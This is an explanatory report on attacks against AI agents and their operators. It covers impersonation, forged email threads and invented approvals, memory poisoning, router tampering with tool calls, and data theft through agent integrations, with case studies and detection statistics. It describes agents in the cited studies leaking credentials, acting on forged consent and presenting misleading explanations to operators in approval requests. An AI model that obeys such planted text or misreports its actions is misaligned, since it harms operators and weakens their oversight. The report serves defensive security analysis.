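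Names can also mislead an agent about other agents. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that delegate work to helper agents, one of which had a harmful goal. When the researchers swapped the labels showing which helpers came from the lead agent's own model family, the lead agent obtained the harmful helper's answer nearly three times as often. Even when another helper contradicted that answer, the lead agent acted on it in 72% of cases on average. Hiding the labels was the most consistent of the three defences tested. The results suggest that a displayed identity can outweigh contrary evidence, though the study did not measure how agents treat someone posing as their operator.

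### Posing as an employee to ServiceNow's agents

In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found a flaw in ServiceNow, a platform that large organisations use for tasks such as ordering equipment and reporting computer problems. The flaw let an impostor command a company's AI agents without stealing any employee's credentials.

Employees can reach ServiceNow's chatbot from outside programs such as Slack, so ServiceNow has to check which program is calling and which employee is using it. For certain connections meant for AI agents, it verified the program with a secret that was the same for every ServiceNow customer, and identified the employee by email address alone. Anyone who knew the secret could supply an employee's address, and ServiceNow would treat their requests as coming from that employee. They didn't have to go through the company's login page, which required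 a second proof of identity.

By itself this was a modest problem. An attacker could message the support staff in an employee's name, but the reply went to an address the attacker didn't control. But the attacker could reach ServiceNow's AI agents the same way, and those agents could change records. In his demonstration, Costello posed as an administrator and had an agent create a new account with administrator rights. He then reset the account's password and logged in.

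The agent asked for confirmation before each of the two changes. Costello could not see these questions, but he could send the approvals anyway, and the agent accepted them as the administrator's. An impostor with a stolen Claude session can likewise approve his own requests.

On 30 October, a week after AppOmni's report, ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts by changing the secret and removing the powerful agent. The official record of the flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), appeared on 12 January 2026. ServiceNow said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. Costello's demonstration is therefore good evidence of what an impostor could have done, but it does not show that any customer was harmed. AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow's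 agents, says companies may have built the same weakness into their own connections. It advises them to require a second proof of identity when a chat user is first linked to an employee's account.

### The exposed keys at Moltbook

On Moltbook, an attacker could impersonate the agent instead of its operator. Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents that became popular, mostly among OpenClaw users, within days of its launch in January 2026. The security company Wiz reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that it found the site's database open to anyone, with login keys for 1.5 million registered agents, 35,000 email addresses and private messages from 4,060 conversations. O'Reilly found the same fault independently. He told Gizmodo's *It Turns Out Social Media for AI Agents Is a Security Nightmare* that an attacker could "fully impersonate any agent on the platform".

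An attacker who posts through someone's agent could damage the operator's reputation if people associate the agent with her. O'Reilly gave the example of Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI.

The keys gave access to agents' accounts on Moltbook, but the agents ran elsewhere and held their other credentials separately. A thief could post under an agent's name without being able to read its operator's mail. Transformer therefore overstated what the keys could do when it wrote that the fault exposed control of the agents themselves. Some private messages did contain keys to other services, including OpenAI API keys, which a thief could use outside Moltbook.

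Wiz contacted Moltbook's maintainer on the evening of 31 January, and the last of several fixes was in place about three hours later. Wiz had also been able to edit existing posts, and proved it by changing one. It did not report finding another intruder, but wrote that the fault cast doubt on every post, vote and score from the period of exposure.

### Working out who acted

Even without the stolen keys, it would have been unclear who wrote the posts on Moltbook. The database linked the 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, and the site could not check whether a program or a human had written a post. A post under an agent's name could therefore have come from the agent, its owner or a stranger. An investigator faces the same three possibilities with an operator's emails and files after an agent's credentials are stolen.

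Records can identify the wrong person. ServiceNow processed an impostor's requests as if they came from the employee whose email address he gave, so any record of the requester's identity would have named the victim. To tell a thief from an agent, an investigator has to compare records from different places. If the mail service logged an email at 14:02 and the agent's transcript shows no such action, someone probably used a copied token elsewhere. An unfamiliar network address would support that conclusion.

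The comparison fails if the thief controls the gateway, because his requests then come from the agent's usual address and he may be able to alter the transcript. If he typed his orders into the operator's own input box, the agent did send the email, and the transcript will show the operator apparently asking for it. The remaining evidence is whatever he couldn't change, such as the gateway's connection records if another system stored a copy.

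Some proposals would tie every agent more firmly to a person. *AI Identity* (2026) describes credentials that name both the agent and its owner, so that an auditor can trace each action to a person. Such credentials would help when an agent makes a mistake and nobody admits to running it. But if a thief copied one and could use it elsewhere, an auditor would trace the thief's actions to the operator whose credential was stolen.

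Impersonation also makes it harder for an operator to prove that she was not involved, and it gives a dishonest operator an excuse. She can send a message, regret it and blame a thief, and the service's log entry will be consistent with either account. Transformer asks whether the attacker, the negligent user or the AI company should be held responsible for a hijacked agent's actions, and leaves the question open. If the answer depends on the operator's negligence, someone must first establish that she did not give the order herself.

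## Inserting messages and commands into conversations

A thief can pose as the operator in a new message, or he can add text to an exchange already under way, where readers have more reason to trust it. He can insert the text into a conversation between people, the agent's own history and memory, or the traffic between the agent and its model.

| Where the text goes | What the thief adds | Who relies on it | What can follow | Access he needs |
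|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thread between people | A reply from the operator's account | Her contacts, and any agent that reads the thread | Goods, money or files go to the wrong place | A token or login that can write in that service |
| The agent's history or memory | A false record of what the operator said or the agent did | The agent, sometimes for months | The agent acts on an approval nobody gave | Control of the gateway, or a way to make the agent save the text |
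| Traffic between agent and model | A changed or additional command | The agent | The agent does something the model never chose | Control of a router |

### Replies in an existing thread

Suppose the operator has ordered forty laptops by email, and the supplier's staff write back to ask for the delivery address. A thief with a token for the operator's mailbox replies first, in the same thread, and gives the address of a storage unit. The staff are expecting a reply, and if they scroll up to check, they find the real order and prices. A new email announcing a change of address would have to give a reason for the change, and it would arrive unexpectedly, with no order above it.

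The trick can fail. If the operator answers too, the supplier has two addresses and will probably call her.

Fraudsters used stolen mailboxes this way long before AI agents existed, but now an agent may be among the readers. The supplier's agent might process the reply, or the operator's own agent might read the thread and treat the thief's line as her decision.

Agents, too, are more likely to act on text from a sender they recognize. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang et al., 2026) tested OpenClaw and two similar programs by planting harmful text in simulated workplaces with files, old mail and colleagues. In one comparison, the researchers made eight attacks on an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, each aimed at five planted secrets. When the workspace files gave the colleagues' names, the agent leaked all 40 secrets. When the researchers replaced the names with job titles but left the harmful content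 unchanged, it leaked 19. They think it leaked fewer because it could no longer match the sender of a message to a colleague it knew about.

The request also had to suit the sender's job. The agent disclosed data in response to a message in the treasurer's name, but not to one in the name of the chief financial officer, who ranks higher. These are small tests of a single model. But an attacker who replies from a stolen account, in a thread about the account owner's work, already has the right name and job.

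### The agent's history and memory

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the gateway sends it the earlier conversation each time. The model has no other record of what happened. An attacker who controls the gateway can edit the conversation to add events that never happened, such as an approval from the operator or a safety check by the agent.

Many agents also keep a memory, a set of notes that they carry over into later sessions. MITRE found in February 2026 that OpenClaw stored web page text, operator orders and the output of add-on skills in the same memory, with no expiry dates and no labels to show how far the agent should trust each note.

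A false note can therefore outlast the theft that made it possible:

1. On Monday, a thief who controls the gateway adds a note that the operator has approved all invoices under $2,000 from a certain firm.
2. On Tuesday, the operator discovers the break-in, shuts him out and replaces every password and token.
3. On Friday, the firm, which belongs to the thief, emails an invoice. The agent finds the note and pays the invoice, using the operator's new credentials.

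Replacing the stolen token makes the service reject requests that use the old one, but the note stays in the agent's memory. By Friday the thief no longer needs access, since anyone can send an invoice. The plan fails if the agent has to ask before each payment, or if the operator reads through the memory and deletes the note.

Changing passwords alone would not have ended HiddenLayer's attack either, because the planted text had become part of the agent's instructions. MITRE rates poisoning an agent's memory or conversation as "demonstrated", which is below "realized", its rating for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents.

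*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* describes how an attacker without access to an agent's memory files can plant false records in them just by asking the agent questions and reading its answers. The agent saves the exchange and later retrieves it as an example of how to handle a different request. This is mainly a danger for agents that keep one memory for several users.

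A false entry also doesn't have to contain an order to mislead an agent. Wei and colleagues compared three fake compliance alerts on web pages. Two told the agent to update a record, and it refused both times, though in one case it repeated the false value in its warning. The third only stated that two values did not match, and the agent accepted this and listed it as a serious obstacle in a report for a vice president. These are only three cases, but they suggest that a model trained to distrust planted orders may still accept false claims.

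### Traffic between the agent and the model

When a task requires action, the model's answer contains a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and specifies how the agent should use it. Anyone who controls a router between the agent and the model can rewrite the tool call.

The agent may never contact the model provider directly. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent presents a key that the router issued. The router then picks one of its own accounts with a provider, attaches that account's key and forwards the request.

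Suppose the model tells a coding agent to install a common software package, and the router substitutes one that an attacker has published under nearly the same name. The agent can check that the answer arrived over an encrypted connection from the router the operator chose, that its format is correct, and that the tool exists, but the altered call passes all three checks. To notice the change, the agent would need the model's original answer or a provider's signature on it. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) found no major provider that signed its tool calls.

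Training a model to resist prompt injection doesn't help, because the attacker alters the command after the model has answered correctly. A request for confirmation may still protect the operator, but it shows her only the altered command, so she can't compare it with the original.

Liu and colleagues sent altered calls to four agent programs, including OpenClaw and Claude Code. None checked whether the call was the model's own. This part of the study measured whether the calls arrived in a usable form, not how often an agent would carry them out. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that in July, in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, with 400 malicious insertions and four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. Without added safeguards, none of the agents stopped any of the attacks. In the crudest version, the router replaced the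 model's whole answer. In subtler ones, it kept the genuine actions and added another, or rewrote the model's explanation to match the malicious command. An operator who read that explanation before approving the command would see no mismatch.

### Tampering among 428 routers

To find out whether real routers do this, Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid ones from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They opened an account with each router, connected a coding agent in an isolated test environment and gave it programming tasks. They ran every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, changed files and new processes. They also let some of their own credentials pass through the routers, including keys to AWS (Amazon's cloud service) and an Ethereum wallet, and watched whether anyone used them later.

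*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post that works through the study in detail, breaks down the results:

| What the researchers observed | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in a tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Malicious code that appeared only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Later use of a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Theft from a planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

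The two routers in the second row are among the eight in the first. The count of nine includes only routers that turned a tool call into a command or package under an attacker's control.

Nine is also a minimum, because other routers in the sample may tamper only under conditions that the researchers' tests didn't meet. One of the nine behaved normally for the first 50 requests. Another tampered only with sessions in which the agent ran commands without asking for approval and the project was written in the programming languages Rust or Go.

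It is harder to say who used the planted credentials. A router often forwards requests to a second router, which may forward them to a third, and each can read everything. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026) points out that the thief could have been anywhere along such a chain, or an automated scanner could have picked up a leaked key. The same doubt applies to the theft of less than $50 from the wallet.

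The rate of about 2% (nine of 428) applies to this sample, not to routers in general. Most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities that resell access to models, and the researchers left out services for large companies and invitation-only ones. *The Cost of Proxies* calls it a sample from the part of the market most likely to be problematic. The paid group, with one bad router among 28, is also too small to show whether tampering is less likely with paid routers.

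An attacker can also take over an honest router. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used program for running routers. These versions collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. Liu and colleagues say the attackers made the software's installation process fetch the wrong component. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* instead traces the attack to a stolen publishing token, a key that lets its holder release new versions in a project's name. If that is right, one stolen credential gave the attackers the ability to read and alter the traffic of everyone who installed those versions. However, the reported harm was theft rather than altered tool calls.

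### The decoy studies

Liu and colleagues also ran two studies of how traffic reaches strangers through routers that look harmless. In the first, they deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups popular with router operators. Strangers used it to process 100 million tokens of text (units of usage, unrelated to login tokens) and run more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

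This exposed the people who used the key. Their sessions ran on the researchers' account, and the researchers could see several credentials in at least one session. Some of these people may have been customers of a router that was using the leaked key without telling them, but the researchers could not determine how the traffic reached their account. Owning the key let the researchers read the sessions but not change the model's responses.

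For the second study, the researchers set up routers with weak security as decoys, on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. Visitors from 147 addresses made more than 40,000 unauthorised attempts to get in, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. Other people's routers then began sending live traffic through the decoys. About two billion tokens of text passed through, and the researchers found 99 credentials in 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or computers. Users couldn't tell that their traffic was passing through the decoys, because they choose only the first router in a chain and can't see the rest.

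In 401 of the 440 sessions, the agent was running commands without human approval. The researchers concluded that the simplest kind of tampering would have been enough to change what those agents did. This doesn't show that anyone attacked the sessions. The share could also be lower among other operators, because people who send their work through chains of cheap routers may be more willing to turn off approval.

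### Forged messages from outsiders

An attacker without any credentials can sometimes get similar results by sending the agent a message that contains a forgery. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) examines one method. When an agent fetches an email, the mail service supplies the sender's address and the attacker supplies the body, but the model receives both as a single run of text with punctuation between the parts. If the body imitates that layout, the model may read part of it as a second email from someone else, such as the operator's colleague. The models sometimes accepted rough imitations, which an ordinary program would reject because it requires exact punctuation.

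Across six models, this worked in 31% to 43% of attempts on a common data format. In a simulated office, ordinary planted instructions succeeded against an agent running GPT-5.2 in 0.2% of attempts, while forged data succeeded in 49.1%. A prompt-injection filter detected none of the 108 forgeries because they contained no suspicious instructions. They gave the agent false information to use while it did what the operator had asked.

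The researchers also attacked Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, three widely used coding agents. In one attack, a comment on GitHub appeared to come from a project's maintainer, and the agents ran the command it recommended. In another, the description of a proposed code change contained a false record of the agent inspecting the code and finding it harmless. The agents treated the inspection as done and accepted the malicious change. All three agents ask for approval before running commands, but their requests included mistaken explanations, such as that the maintainer had recommended the command. An operator who relied on such an explanation would probably have approved the request.

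Other outsiders forge a whole conversation. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, built simulated versions of more than 50 services, including Gmail and the customer database Salesforce. In one case, the attacker emailed an invented thread in which the user seemed to approve releasing some data. The agent inferred the user's consent, retrieved confidential data and sent it to the attacker. Chen and colleagues don't give a separate success rate for forged threads. Across all their attacks through third-party material, the success rate ranged from 17.7% for OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 to 55.7% for an agent built with Google's software. They kept only attacks that had already worked on another agent, so attacks picked at random would succeed less often.

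*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) measured this kind of forgery more directly. It tested an email assistant, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, that had permission to read mail but not to send it. Simple emails claiming that the assistant was allowed to reply succeeded in 0.67% of cases. A second model then rewrote each email until it worked, with up to 15 attempts in each of three runs, and success rose to 96.7%. Most often, the rewritten email quoted an invented earlier message from the user. In one example, the assistant flagged the original email as a prompt injection, but after the rewrite it reported that the user had "explicitly stated" her permission.

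### What a stolen credential adds

All these outsiders depend on the agent misreading something, but a thief with a token for the operator's mailbox doesn't, because his message really does come from her account. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that an agent could verify an approval by asking the user or by requiring cryptographic proof of who sent it. An invented quotation would fail either test, and a search of the operator's sent mail would find no original. But a reply sent with her token would be in her sent mail, and the mail service would authenticate it as coming from her account. Asking the operator would still expose the thief, unless he could intercept the question.

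The token also lets the thief read the real thread, so he doesn't need a long series of attempts. It helps him convince human readers too, because an email with an invented conversation still comes from someone they don't know.

A thief with a credential for the operator's accounts can write instructions there, but the agent may not obey them. In tests by Wei and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded credentials or carried out a destructive action on OpenClaw, however the harmful text reached it. But 65% of the attempts to extract other data succeeded.

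A mail or Slack token also doesn't give a thief direct access to the agent's memory files or its traffic with the model. For that, he needs control of the gateway, which lets him write to the memory and send the agent's requests through his own router by changing the address they go to. He can also edit the agent's skill files. Wei and colleagues found that harmful text was most effective in these files, where attacks succeeded 69% of the time on average, compared with 61% for email and 38% for web pages. If the operator connected her agent to a malicious router herself, the router's owner can alter the agent's commands without any of her credentials.

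## Taking data out through the agent's normal connections

A thief who only wants to copy data doesn't have to message anyone or change anything, but he still has to get the data out of the company's network. Traditionally that meant moving files to his own computer, and many companies watch for large transfers to unfamiliar places. An agent's integrations give him routes the company has already approved, which is why O'Reilly warned that this kind of theft would look like normal traffic.

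The attacker's requests carry the agent's own credentials, so there is no obvious reason for a service to refuse them. But in the best-documented case, the Salesloft Drift thefts of August 2025, the thieves left many signs that something was wrong, and at least two large victims still learned of the thefts from someone else.

### Why the theft resembles ordinary work

Suppose a firm's agent answers staff questions about customers by looking up records in Salesforce, where the firm keeps its customer details. A thief who has copied the agent's Salesforce token requests some of the same records. Salesforce accepts the token and returns the records.

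If a thief uses the stolen token on his own computer, the records travel from Salesforce to him without crossing the firm's network, so equipment monitoring that network can't record the transfer. If he instead has the agent save the records in Google Drive and collects them with a second stolen token, the firm's network carries the same kind of encrypted traffic to Google that it carries every day.

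A service also can't tell why an agent made a request. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* that OpenClaw and similar programs use one shared set of credentials for all their outgoing calls. When the agent sends an email, Google can't tell whether the instruction came from the operator, an add-on skill or a planted document.

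### What may still differ

Defenders may detect a thief by the amount of data he takes, the type, origin and timing of his requests, and the software that sends them. Compared with replaying the token (using a copy of it from somewhere else), he leaves fewer of these signs if he makes the agent itself send the data, but to do that he needs control of the gateway or planted text that the agent obeys.

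| Sign | The agent's ordinary work | Thief replaying the token elsewhere | Thief making the agent send the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | A few records at a time | Often everything the token can read | Often more than usual |
| Type of request | Looks up particular records | Lists and counts what is there, then exports it | May include unusual searches or new recipients |
| Source address | The gateway's | Usually unfamiliar | The gateway's |
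| Client software | The agent's | Often a different program | The agent's |
| Timing | Follows the operator's requests and schedules | Matches nothing in the agent's transcript | Matches the transcript, unless he has altered it |

A thief can disguise some of this. Programs usually send their name and version with each request, but he can send a false name. A familiar name is therefore little proof that a request came from the agent, though an unfamiliar one is still useful evidence of theft. He can rent a server in the right country, but he can't easily use the gateway's exact address without breaking into its network. He can also limit himself to a few records a day, though the operator may then replace the token before he finishes.

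The type of request is harder to disguise. A thief in an unfamiliar account usually has to look around first, for example by listing every kind of record in it. A working agent seldom has to do this, because its developers already know which records it needs.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts of August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. It belongs to Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. Many companies connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts to track their dealings with customers, and Drift held an OAuth token for each connection. Because one supplier held all these tokens, the thieves didn't have to infect each company's computers.

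Investigators from Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, found that an intruder had access to a Salesloft GitHub account from March to June 2025, according to The Record. The intruder downloaded files, added a guest user and studied the systems of both Salesloft and Drift. The intruder later entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and stole customers' tokens. In September, CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account or why the tokens were stored in that cloud environment.

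Google published the first detailed account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), on 26 August. It dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August and attributes them to a group Google calls UNC6395. The main records exported from Salesforce were support cases, customer accounts, users and sales opportunities. The group then searched the copies for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud, and access tokens for Snowflake, a service that stores and analyses data. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the group mainly wanted credentials it could try on other systems.

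Salesloft initially understated the damage when it said that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the group had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.

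#### How many organisations lost data

Austin Larsen of Google said the company knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations", according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*. Salesforce said the thefts had affected a "small number of customers". Both statements can be true, because Google was counting possible victims and Salesforce has a very large number of customers.

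The group targeted more than 700 companies, according to CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*. Okta was one of them and lost no data, so the number of organisations that lost data is probably below Google's figure, unless Google missed many victims. When the article was published, nearly 40 companies, more than half of them security companies, had said publicly that the attacks involved them.

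#### Nine days at Cloudflare

One victim, the internet security company Cloudflare (2025), published its own reconstruction on 2 September. The times are in UTC.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 August, 11:51 | The intruder tried a token that Cloudflare had apparently issued to one of its customers. It was invalid. |
| 12 August, 22:14 | The intruder logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with the credential for the Drift connection and listed the kinds of record in it. |
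| 13 August, 19:33 | The intruder looked up the structure of support cases and ran a broad search of them, which returned a fairly large batch of data. |
| 14 August | Over several hours, the intruder counted accounts, contacts and users, studied how staff handled cases, and looked up Salesforce's limits on automated requests. |
| 16 August, 19:26 | After nearly 48 hours without activity, the intruder returned and counted the support cases. |
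| 17 August, 11:11 | The intruder logged in from a new address and exported the text of the support cases in just over three minutes. |
| 17 August, 11:15 | The intruder deleted the export job. |
| 20 August | Salesloft revoked Drift's connections to Salesforce and published a notice. Cloudflare did not yet know that this concerned it. |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare about the misuse. |

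The stolen text contained subject lines, correspondence and contact details, but no attachments. Some customers had pasted credentials into support messages while describing a problem, although Cloudflare doesn't ask them to. Cloudflare searched the same text for its own credentials, found 104 API tokens and replaced them all. It found no suspicious activity involving those tokens.

Cloudflare believes that the intruder looked up the request limits to stay under them and avoid detection. An alarm set to go off only when an integration exceeded its limit would then not have gone off during the theft. The export also needed very few requests, because a bulk export can return a whole category of records as one job. Counting requests is therefore a poor way to measure how much data has left.

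The intruder deleted the job within half a minute of the export finishing. This removed the most obvious evidence, but Cloudflare used other logs to work out what the intruder had done. Larsen and colleagues likewise report that the group deleted its query jobs but didn't affect the logs. The group could apparently delete the jobs it had created but not Salesforce's other records.

#### The signs that the thieves left

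To a check of the token alone, the thieves' requests looked legitimate. They differed from Drift's ordinary work in several other ways:

- **Source address.** At Cloudflare, the connections came from one server at Amazon and another at DigitalOcean, a company that rents out servers. Google also listed addresses belonging to Tor, a network that hides where its users are. A website's chat agent has little reason to connect through Tor. The Amazon address was less conspicuous, because Drift also ran on Amazon's cloud, so a check of the hosting company alone might have let it through.
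- **Client software.** Some requests carried the names of general-purpose programming tools. One name described a program for fetching data from many Salesforce customers.
- **Type of request.** The intruder asked how many records there were and how Salesforce organised them. An integration that already works would seldom need to ask either question.
- **Volume.** The final export took the text of Cloudflare's support cases all at once.

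The export took place on a Sunday, but the timing was a weaker sign because website visitors also write to chat agents at weekends. Comparing Drift's record of its conversations with Salesforce's record of requests would have helped more, since no website visitor's question would explain an export of old support cases.

Cloudflare did not detect the theft from any of these signs while it was happening. It learned of the misuse from Salesforce and Salesloft, 11 days after the first login and six days after the export. CyberScoop reported that Zscaler, another security company, received its first alert from Salesforce a week after the thefts ended. Salesforce warned that unauthorised addresses had been using Zscaler's Drift token. By then the thieves had copied customers' names, contact details and licence information, along with text from some support cases.

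Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July, for unrelated reasons, but had left the token active and planned to retire it by the end of August. Because the token had almost no legitimate traffic, nearly any use of it should have been suspicious.

Okta had set up its Salesforce account to accept connections only from approved addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that somebody tried to use a stolen Drift token from an unauthorised address and failed. Okta wasn't much quicker to notice than the other companies, because it found the attempts only when it searched its logs after hearing about the thefts. By then the restriction had already blocked the attempts.

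David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, suspected that one automated script had hit every company at once, because the attempts were brief and the attackers did not persist. Cloudflare recorded repeated visits on five days, which suggests a more deliberate process. The two accounts are compatible because Okta saw only failed attempts at the first step. Google's researchers also told CyberScoop that the group used a program to automate the theft from each organisation, and such a program could run in stages.

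The FBI confirmed that the thieves had used Drift's tokens to take data from Salesforce accounts, and that revoking the tokens on 20 August ended this access. Attackers used the method again from late October 2025, when they stole and replayed valid tokens from Gainsight, another application that companies connect to Salesforce, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*. The number of affected organisations was not disclosed.

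These cases are strong evidence that thieves can take large amounts of data through an agent's existing connection, but weaker evidence that such thefts are hard to tell from normal traffic. The thieves replayed the tokens from elsewhere and made requests that Drift had little reason to make, and Okta stopped them without anyone having to recognise a subtle pattern.

### When the agent itself sends the data

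Okta's restriction would not have stopped a thief who controlled Drift itself, because the requests would have come from Drift's approved addresses. The same applies to a thief who controls the gateway of an agent like OpenClaw. A service that ties tokens to the agent's private key would also accept that thief's requests, because the real agent is making them.

The remaining evidence is the content of the request and its connection with the operator's work. Suppose the agent normally emails a one-page sales summary to the firm's accountant on Mondays, but on Wednesday it emails the full customer list to an address it has never used. Each change could be innocent, because operators change their plans and agents often write to new people. Together, the changes would justify asking the operator whether she ordered the email.

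Attackers can send stolen data out through a service the agent already uses. Zorz (2026), in *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant*, reports that the security company Darktrace demonstrated this in a laboratory with a model provider's own service. The method did not rely on a flaw in the provider's platform, and Darktrace had not seen criminals use it.

#### Secrets in outgoing calls and local logs

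Agents also send out secrets when nobody has stolen anything, which makes an unusual message harder to interpret. In June 2026, Niu and colleagues measured how often this happens in OpenClaw and two related programs, NemoClaw and SeClaw. They ran each program with five language models and set each of the 15 combinations 406 tasks. The working files contained fake credentials, each with a unique marker. After every task, an automated search looked for the markers in up to nine places, including the agent's replies, its outgoing messages, its memory and the gateway's log. The agents used a simulated version of Google Workspace, so no real account was at risk.

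In 146 of the tasks, the question was whether credentials would cross a boundary that they should not cross. Some of these tasks involved a malicious email or document, but in others the user simply made an ordinary request:

- **Outgoing calls (22 tasks).** The user asked the agent to do something reasonable, such as email a file or upload it to Google Drive, and the file contained a password. If the agent sent it unchanged, the password reached the outside service. The gateway also wrote the full contents of the call to its local log, so the same action leaked the password in two places.
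- **Local logs (10 tasks).** All three programs hid recognisable credentials on the operator's screen but wrote them in full to the log file. When the user later asked the agent to read the log and explain its recent actions, the agent could repeat the credentials in its reply.
- **Earlier conversation (12 tasks).** The agent read a password for one job, such as repairing a database connection. Later in the same conversation it was asked for something unrelated, such as a guide for new staff, and could copy the password into that.

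The next table gives the results for all 146 tasks on OpenClaw and on SeClaw, which has extra security features. The success rate is the percentage of tasks that the researchers counted as successful attacks. The security score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means no planted credential leaked. A leaked database password lowers the score more than a leaked application token.

| Model | Success rate, OpenClaw | Success rate, SeClaw | Security score, OpenClaw | Security score, SeClaw |
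|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 60.3% | 30.1% | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 14.4% | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.5% | 50.0% | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.2% | 41.1% | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2% | 17.1% | 0.67 | 0.94 |

NemoClaw's results were close to OpenClaw's. It had the lowest success rate of all, 4.8%, when it ran Claude Opus 4.6.

SeClaw's protections seem to have made three of the five models worse by success rate, but only Gemini 3 Flash worse by score. The two measures can differ because many leaks are partial. For example, an agent may hide an API key but reveal the database password beside it. Claude's success rate on OpenClaw was only 8.2%, but its score of 0.67 means that on average about a third of the planted credentials leaked, weighted by their importance.

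SeClaw's features sometimes opened new leaks. On OpenClaw, an agent wrote notifications as free text and could leave a credential out. SeClaw gave the agent a form with a required message field, and some models filled it in with the real credential. SeClaw also kept fuller records of the agent's actions, which could include credentials unless the model removed them. In the tasks about logs, Gemini 3 Flash scored only 0.03 on SeClaw, while Claude Opus 4.6, which removed credentials more often, scored 0.91.

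Niu and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke leaks, so these figures don't show how often agents leak credentials in everyday use. All five models also have successors that the tests did not cover. But the finding about the logs depends less on the model, because the gateway records the agent's calls regardless of what the model later writes about them.

An outgoing email that contains a password may be the work of a thief or a mistake by the agent. The password needs replacing in either case, but the email alone doesn't prove that anyone broke in. The gateway's log could help investigators reconstruct a theft, but it may also contain credentials that the thief has not yet found. Hiding those credentials before the gateway writes them to disk would reduce this danger and still leave a record of which tools the agent used and when.

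### How many alarms would be false

A fixed rule about network addresses may be enough to catch a thief who replays a token from elsewhere. Detection is harder when the agent itself sends the data, because a detector then has to classify the agent's behaviour as normal or unusual, and it will sometimes be wrong. Thefts are rare, so even a small error rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones.

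Suppose a company runs 200 agents that together make 1,000,000 calls a day to outside services. A thief controls one of the agents, and 20 of its calls are malicious. The company's detector examines every call, catches 95% of the malicious ones, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones.

- True alarms: 20 × 0.95 = 19
- False alarms: 999,980 × 0.001 = about 1,000

Only 19 of about 1,019 alarms are true because, although the detector makes few mistakes per call, there are about 50,000 innocent calls for every malicious one. If an analyst needs five minutes per alarm, checking them all takes about 85 hours, which is more than ten people can do in an eight-hour day.

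The company could instead judge each agent's whole day as a single item, which leaves only 200 items, one of them malicious. Suppose a second detector, used for these items, also catches 95% of malicious ones but is ten times as likely as the first to flag an innocent one.

| | Judging each call | Judging each agent's day |
|---|---|---|
| Items per day | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| Malicious items | 20 | 1 |
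| Malicious items caught | 95% | 95% |
| Innocent items wrongly flagged | 0.1% | 1% |
| True alarms per day | 19 | 0.95 on average |
| False alarms per day | About 1,000 | 1.99 on average |
| Share of alarms that are true | About 1 in 54 | About 1 in 3 |

The company now gets about three alarms a day, and on average one of them is true. The improvement comes from having fewer innocent items. A 1% false alarm rate on 199 innocent items produces about two false alarms, whereas a 0.1% rate on nearly a million produces about a thousand.

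An analyst can investigate three alarms properly. Judging a whole day of activity together also lets the detector combine signs that mean little alone. At Cloudflare, a request to count the support cases might have been harmless by itself, but it would have been much more suspicious from an integration that had just studied the structure of those cases and looked up the request limits. The intruder spread this preparation over most of a week, so the useful period there was longer than a day.

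But if the detector waits until midnight, a thief who exports the data in three minutes that morning will have finished long before the alarm. The alarm also doesn't identify the malicious calls, so an analyst still has to find those 20 among the 5,000 calls an agent makes on an average day.

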